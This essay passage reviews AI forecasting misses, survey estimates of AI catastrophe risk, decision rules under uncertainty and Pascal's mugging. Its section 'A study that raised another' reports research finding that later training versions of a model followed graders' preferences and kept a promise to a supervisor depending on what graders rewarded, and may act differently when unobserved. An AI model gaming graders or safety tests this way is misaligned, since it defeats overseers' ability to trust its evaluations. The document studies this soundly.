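Most of these misses come from the same 18 months, so a single burst of progress could explain nearly all of them. Over a longer period the pattern is less clear. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of progress "just right".

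Researchers have brought forward their forecast of when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the surveys, reports that they gave 2061 when asked in 2016 and 2042 when asked in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But when the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same but produced dates 56 years apart, so neither date deserves much trust.

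The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found the same overconfidence on both sides. He asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain a future result, such as an AI's rank in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest surprise of 2026 was in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had celebrated when a model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that current models could solve problems of about contest difficulty. He was describing the models rather than making a prediction, but his description was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture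 Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which he wrote "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that he ran the whole proof through two separately written checkers and found no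 errors.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median AI researcher expected AI to solve problems of this kind around 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. A strict judge might not count a proof that a mathematician helped to find, but OpenAI had already announced in September that thousands of its AI agents had solved another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). Specialists were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one October result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction".

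### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody had said that the Riemann hypothesis was impossible to prove. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, was a claim of impossibility, but it was about all methods of computing, not AI specifically.

In the puzzle 3-SAT, the solver must set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which names three switch settings and requires at least one of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. A better method might lower the exponent, but adding a certain number of switches would still double the work.

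*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the algorithm that OpenAI's AI found. The exponent in its running time is proportional to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for any positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false. The fraction shrinks so slowly that going from a million switches to 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, only halves it. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

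Nobody claimed to have proved the hypothesis. Researchers used it because it implied that many other problems were hard too, and those problems may still be hard. Before the refutation, *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, a seminar abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, pointed out that much would follow whether the hypothesis was true or false. The hypothesis was therefore a much more careful claim than Rutherford's or Newcomb's, and its failure is weaker evidence against experts who say they have a proof.

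It is better evidence about one common reason for calling things impossible, which is that many people have tried and failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed this hypothesis and two similar ones. He offered little beyond his own opinion and the fact that many people had looked for faster methods without success. AI has now refuted all three hypotheses, though a fourth conjecture he mentions, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. Failed attempts by people show how hard a problem is for people, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI can solve it. Fortnow had explained in a 2018 post on Computational Complexity why such claims are vulnerable. One algorithm is enough to show that a method exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out infinitely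 many.

The improvements on the other two problems were also tiny. One of these problems was 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods had needed about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and the new one needs about *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, all else being equal. Gasarch suggested that researchers could now conjecture that nobody will get below *n*^1.5, "at least until AI" does.

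### Promises that failed

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took 40 years, and the theorem took nearly 70. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. Dreyfus, who was writing partly against Simon, was more accurate about those twenty years.

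Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and meant only reading images. Radiologists also examine patients and advise other doctors, so a machine could match them at reading scans without replacing them.

Driverless cars are the most familiar example. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they arrived years after the dates Musk and others had given.

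AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five forecasts by August 2026. One, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site marked the other four as missed: Hinton's forecast and three for 2025. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Anthropic's Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The site selects the most publicized forecasts, and it marks a forecast as missed once its date passes, even if it comes true later.

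The records of skeptics and optimists are hard to compare. A promise with a date can fail on that date, but "AI will never do this" can fail only when AI does it and can never be confirmed, so a skeptic who has been right for fifty years gets no credit. The evidence does support a narrower conclusion. Skeptics have done badly lately on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as games, exams and proofs, while optimists have done badly at predicting when AI would change jobs and driving, where a machine has to cope with exceptions and other people have to accept it.

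### From ability to danger

After Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligent machines, and members of Congress renewed their calls for a ban, Common Dreams reported. In the same article the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein declares that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming". Her certainty is hard to defend after a year in which AI did what specialists had thought decades away. But a proof about prime numbers is also a long way from a catastrophe. At least four more things would have to be true:

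1. The ability would have to extend to the messy work that a catastrophe would involve, such as running a long operation while people try to stop it.
2. The system would need access to computers, money, laboratories or people willing to act for it.
3. Someone would have to use it to do great harm, or the system would have to pursue a harmful aim of its own.
4. The defenses would have to fail badly enough for the harm to become a catastrophe.

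Critics have concentrated on the first step. Mathematics and programming suit AI because a computer can check the answers, which lets a system learn from millions of attempts. Economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, doubts that great skill in those two fields would carry over to most others. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff work with AI. He finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in that work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

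Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present the most careful version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they see "a growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This finding applies to the agents of 2026, and given the record of the forecasts above, it would be rash to conclude that AI will never do such research well.

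Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. Even if AI found a new drug in a day, doctors would still need years to test it in patients. Todd's scores are consistent with this so far. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction between the prediction that AI would improve quickly, which has come true, and the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not.

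Slow institutions offer less protection against deliberate harm. A criminal can use a capable AI without anyone's approval, while a hospital needs years to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software is useful both to a thief and to the company trying to fix those flaws.

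We learn least about the third step from an AI's ability. Claude's proof is no evidence about what Claude would do with power. The program that ran past its coin in the earlier experiment had the wrong goal but almost no ability. Deep Blue was harmless even though it could beat anyone at chess. People also have an unusual advantage over the machine in mathematics, because they could check 17 million lines within a day without following the argument. Nobody can check a business plan or a military strategy that way, so AI may be hardest to supervise in the tasks where its mistakes or bad aims would do the most harm.

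Trusting the most accurate forecasters can't settle the question either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

The failed predictions about what AI cannot do mainly support Chappell's first premise, that superintelligence might come soon. They make it harder to dismiss the subject by saying that machines will never be capable enough, and they suggest that researchers may have less time to produce something useful. Someone who plans for superintelligence in 2042 and gets it in 2032 has ten fewer years to learn how to control it. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect superintelligence to overwhelm institutions, but they are starting a research organization, and one of its first projects is to measure how close AI has come to automating AI research.

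## How uncertain is the probability of an AI catastrophe?

AI may become very capable sooner than expected, but that does not establish how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People disagree partly about AI itself, but their estimates also differ because they are answering different questions.

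### The questions and the answers

The most quoted figure, a 5% chance of disaster, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others only about disasters of this kind that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because the second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference.

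The researchers' answers also varied widely, which the median doesn't show. The average answer to the first question was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024. When the researchers could name their own worries, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still mention disinformation first when asked an open question.

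Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of a narrower outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, with a financial reward for succeeding, but few people changed their minds.

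*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" result if nobody takes extra precautions. The study counted as catastrophic either a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000, or $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Its results are therefore less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's.

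Researchers' own estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes him as saying that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considers the risk from present models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70%, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. LeCun and Prescod-Weinstein, the physicist who ruled out superintelligence, are at the low extreme.

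| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | Median 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | 2023 | The same, through loss of control | Any | Median 10% |
| 655 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 3% |
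| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, on AI with dangerous capabilities | 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 5 years | Mean 21.5% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams | 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% |
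| LeCun | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", variously defined | Not stated | Below 0.01% |

The period an estimate covers matters as much as its percentage. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least 200 times as high. An estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. Someone who expects a 70% risk without a slowdown and a 10% risk with one, and who thinks a slowdown is 50% likely, should put the overall risk at 40%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that nobody can clearly define a future without precautions, because companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell a product that works.

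### Why people disagree so much

Even people who answer exactly the same question disagree, mainly because there is no base rate for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can estimate the damage from physics and data on nuclear tests. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths so far for a good trend line, and that the line would describe today's technology instead of the technology that people fear.

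There is also no accepted theory to use in place of a base rate. Some researchers have tried to calculate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they were right, we could not tell from their calculations whether people would lose control of it. The forecasters in the tournament explained their estimates mostly with stories. In one, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. In another, it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

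Without data or a theory, people are easily swayed by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question's format. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower estimates.

The results also depend on who chooses to answer. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and worried people may have been keener to do so. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, the median would fall to zero, but the average would still be about 2.4%. Selection can be much stronger in other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that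 people who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began.

Agreement among forecasts can also be misleading. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar among human forecasters, who may start from the published medians and adjust them only slightly. If they are right, future surveys could show a narrower range without anyone having learned more about the risk.

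### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They accept that a probability for a unique event can be meaningful, but they think a forecast made without comparable cases or a theory can't justify restricting people's freedom. They also think the numbers don't communicate much. Lina Khan, as head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

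Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust their estimates of very improbable events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Very improbable events make up a tiny part of what the two are asked to predict, and overstating them barely worsens her score. On Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

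The result depends on the mix of events. If someone tested her only on one-in-a-million events, about 300 would be enough, because her forecasts imply that three of them should happen and almost certainly none would. But that record still might not apply to her forecasts about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons to suspect underestimates as well, but set them aside because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. That is fair in a debate about restrictions, but anyone deciding whether to fund research has to consider both kinds of error.

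A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are a useful addition to scenarios and verbal predictions, and that recording them lets everyone see who is usually right about AI progress. A simpler reply is that every decision relies on some estimate, including a decision to do nothing. A government that spends nothing on AI risk is acting as if the danger were negligible or research useless, whether or not it has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an estimate themselves when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.

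This reply shows that nobody can avoid estimating, but it doesn't make the published estimates any better. A median of 5% from a survey with inconsistent answers is still a poor reason to ban anything. It is more honest to give a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 10,000 units of whatever people value. A research program uses half a unit and removes a tenth of the risk. A restriction on AI forgoes 400 units of benefits and halves the risk. These numbers are all invented. The table compares each policy with doing nothing.

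| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss if nobody acts | Net gain from research | Net gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | −395 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | −350 |
| 5% | 500 | 49.5 | −150 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 199.5 | 600 |

Research is better than doing nothing if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%, and restriction is better than doing nothing only if it is above 8%. Someone who puts the probability between 0.1% and 5% can therefore conclude that research is better than doing nothing and restriction is worse, without settling on a number.

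If the range extends to 20%, as it must for anyone who takes Hinton's or Hubinger's worries seriously enough, research is still worthwhile throughout but restriction depends on the decision rule:

- Some people approve a policy only if it helps across the whole range. They would fund the research and leave restriction undecided.
- A cautious planner who assumes the worst probability in the range would restrict AI.
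- A planner who averages the range has to decide how much weight each part deserves. With equal weight on 0.1% and 20%, the average is about 10%, which favors restriction. With nine times as much weight on the lower figure, it is about 2%, which doesn't.

Research could also settle the question of restriction by showing which side of 8% the true risk is on.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. If the risk is zero, the research in the example wastes half a unit, so it meets the second condition only if it has some other benefit, such as making ordinary AI products more reliable. Much safety research probably has such a benefit. Englander asked that a policy also be good if the risk is high. Funding research alone might fail that test, since at 20% the restriction in the example achieves three times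 as much.

### "Nobody knows" is not good news

Disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe is not a good reason to dismiss the risk. Someone who rejects an estimate of 10% as unreliable should fall back on whatever probability the other evidence supports, which need not be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI forecasts with an unexplained prediction that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. People can ignore that prediction because they already have good reason to think a landing very unlikely. They don't have comparable reasons to think superintelligence very unlikely, and several well-funded companies are trying to build it.

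Spreading credence over several estimates, as Chappell does, can also give a higher average than people expect. Equal weight on 0.01%, 1% and 10% gives an average of about 3.7%. The 10% estimate accounts for nearly all of that, so the average depends heavily on whether that estimate deserves a third of the weight.

Not knowing the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't make it 50%. The lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence also doesn't show by itself that there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because that figure also requires assumptions about when superintelligence will arrive and what it will do.

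### A study that lowered one worry

Researchers can't measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, but they can test some of the steps that might lead to one. For example, many experts fear that AI will help untrained people make dangerous viruses. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems.

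*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks with a harmless virus that resemble the steps of building a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) finished the three main tasks, compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

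So few people succeeded that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were some signs that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and an analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result is decent evidence against a huge effect from those models, but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, and AI has improved a great deal since. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than even experts on computer-based tasks. The remaining obstacle seems to be the practical work, which people learn more easily by watching someone do it.

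In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues recorded how the trial changed people's estimates. They surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

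Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. The narrower range is progress, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved toward the group. By their own forecasts, their median estimate of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

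### A study that raised another

The second worry is that an AI system may behave well only because it expects a reward. Developers train models partly by having a grader, often another program, score their answers. A model might learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what people want, much as the program in the earlier experiment ran past its coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

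Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one programming style and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model mainly follows its graders' preferences, the two copies will write in opposite styles, each using the one its own graders prefer. A bigger difference between the copies means that the model is seeking reward more strongly.

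They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that left out safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The same happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it could not finish its task without it. The late version's likelihood of keeping its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finished work, but this belief made little difference to the early version.

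These results don't show that a model seeks power. They come from one training run, and the versions tested were not the one that OpenAI released to the public. But the results make reassuring evidence harder to trust. A model that acts to get graders' approval may score well on a safety test because it has identified what the test rewards, and act differently when nobody is grading it. Passing such a test therefore lowers the estimated risk by less than it otherwise would. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for this behavior throughout training, not only after release.

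So research has narrowed the range for one specific danger while giving people more reason to doubt the tests for another. The International AI Safety Report covers both, since Saeri and colleagues note that its list of threats runs from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. Its "evidence dilemma" is much harder to resolve for loss of control. Hong and colleagues could measure how much AI helps a novice by giving it to 77 people and counting how many succeeded. Nobody can safely run the same kind of trial on a system that could take over, and no such system exists yet. Researchers have to test weaker models and judge how far the results will carry over. That judgment is one of the main disagreements between people with estimates of 0.01% and 50%.

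## Does the argument justify guarding against any imaginable disaster?

If a large enough loss can make up for a small probability, the precautionary argument may support far more than research on AI. Under Price's rule, the probability needed to take a danger seriously falls as the possible loss, *L*, grows. But anyone who invents a disaster can make the required probability as low as they like by choosing a large enough *L*, without any new evidence.

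### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009) turned this problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return its value many times over. When Pascal refuses, the mugger says that he has magical powers and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the 10 livres in the wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying the prize by its probability gives 100 happy days, 99 more than the money is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

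Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. Every number in the mugger's offer is finite, so Pascal can't reject the offer by objecting to infinite rewards, as critics of his wager about God often do.

Baumann (2009) replied that the mugger can always name a big enough prize because he gets Pascal to state a probability first. A more careful Pascal would believe the mugger less as the promises grew. Pascal does this earlier in the dialogue, when the offer is only money, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000. If the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

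That rule is a good one for strangers' promises, since a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. It helps less with extinction, which would kill about eight billion people regardless of who gives the warning.

### The devil's tickets

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny probability of a large enough outcome can outweigh a sure good. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, because doing so creates problems of its own. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 0.1% chance of failing. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of success, and so on.

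| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 23,000 | 10^23,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement because it makes the prize ten times bigger and hardly changes the chance of getting it. But someone who accepts 23,000 of them has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

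Beckstead and Thomas find that any theory must be one of three kinds. At least one of the trades is not worth making under a "timid" theory, all of them are worth making under a "reckless" theory, and a series of improvements need not end in something better than the starting point under a "non-transitive" theory.

A timid theory implies that, at some point, no prize could make up for a slightly smaller chance of success. The natural explanation is that the value of extra life has a ceiling. Suppose 10 billion happy years come very close to that ceiling, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10 billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. The timid theory ranks the first toss higher because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. A ceiling is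 even harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake, because it can make the value of saving people here depend on how many people are living well in distant galaxies.

A reckless theory is essentially a fanatical one, and it has trouble with a bet called the St. Petersburg gamble. The gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 happy years, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one year to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person would therefore trade any finite prize for a ticket, even though every possible prize is finite, and after winning a billion years would want to give them back to play again.

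Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being almost sure that nobody can ever create infinite value. They can build a utopia or keep researching whether infinite value is possible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on research that never succeeds. This example is awkward for anyone who defends research by pointing to the size of the stakes.

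The non-transitive option, which Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside, allows preferences to run in a circle. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first ticket to the last, might pay a small fee for every swap and end up with the first ticket again and less money.

Being unsure which moral theory is right may not prevent recklessness either. If people weigh moral theories as they weigh other uncertainties, multiplying each theory's values by their credence in it and adding the results, even a small credence in a reckless theory makes their overall choices reckless, because its values have no upper limit. Chappell's method of spreading credence over several estimates of AI risk is safer in this respect, because no estimate can exceed 100%.

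### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Few philosophers defend fanaticism, but Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives are worse. He imagines a donor with $2,000, enough to prevent one death from malaria with certainty. The donor could instead fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better.

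He expects most readers to find this absurd, but he doesn't trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns the Indus Valley, home of a Bronze Age civilization about which historians know little. Suppose that a donor who rejects fanaticism wants the whole history of the world to contain as much good as possible, and is very unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley. The donor can't affect the past, but uncertainty about it makes the total uncertain too. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better, so the donor has to prefer the long shot.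 But the donor also knows that this preference would disappear if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, whatever they found.

Fanatics end up in a similarly strange position. Beckstead and Thomas describe two separate St. Petersburg gambles, A and B. Whatever B turned out to pay, a fanatic would rather have A. But until B's result is known, the fanatic can't call A better, because the gambles are identical. Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but not that they are worse than the consequences of accepting it.

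### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to avoid having to guard against every imaginable disaster is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Regulators do something similar under the name "de minimis", and American agencies often disregard a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million.

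According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that people live only once and don't have time to make enough long-shot bets for one to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so across all of them even fanatical choices will succeed eventually. But his reply works only if the bets are independent. If the mugger has no magic, everyone who gives him a wallet will lose it, even if a billion people do so.

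Ignoring small probabilities has problems of its own. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that the result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person is certain to die in one of 10 million equally likely ways. Someone who ignores any probability below 1 in a million could dismiss each way in turn. *Against the de minimis principle* likewise warns that such rules can lead people to ignore a sure death. Grouping similar outcomes solves this problem, but others remain. Someone who ignores everything below the threshold has no reason to prefer a risk of 1 in a trillion to one of 1 in 2 million. And if the threshold is 1 in a million, a chance just above it of saving one person counts as better than a chance just below it of saving everyone on Earth.

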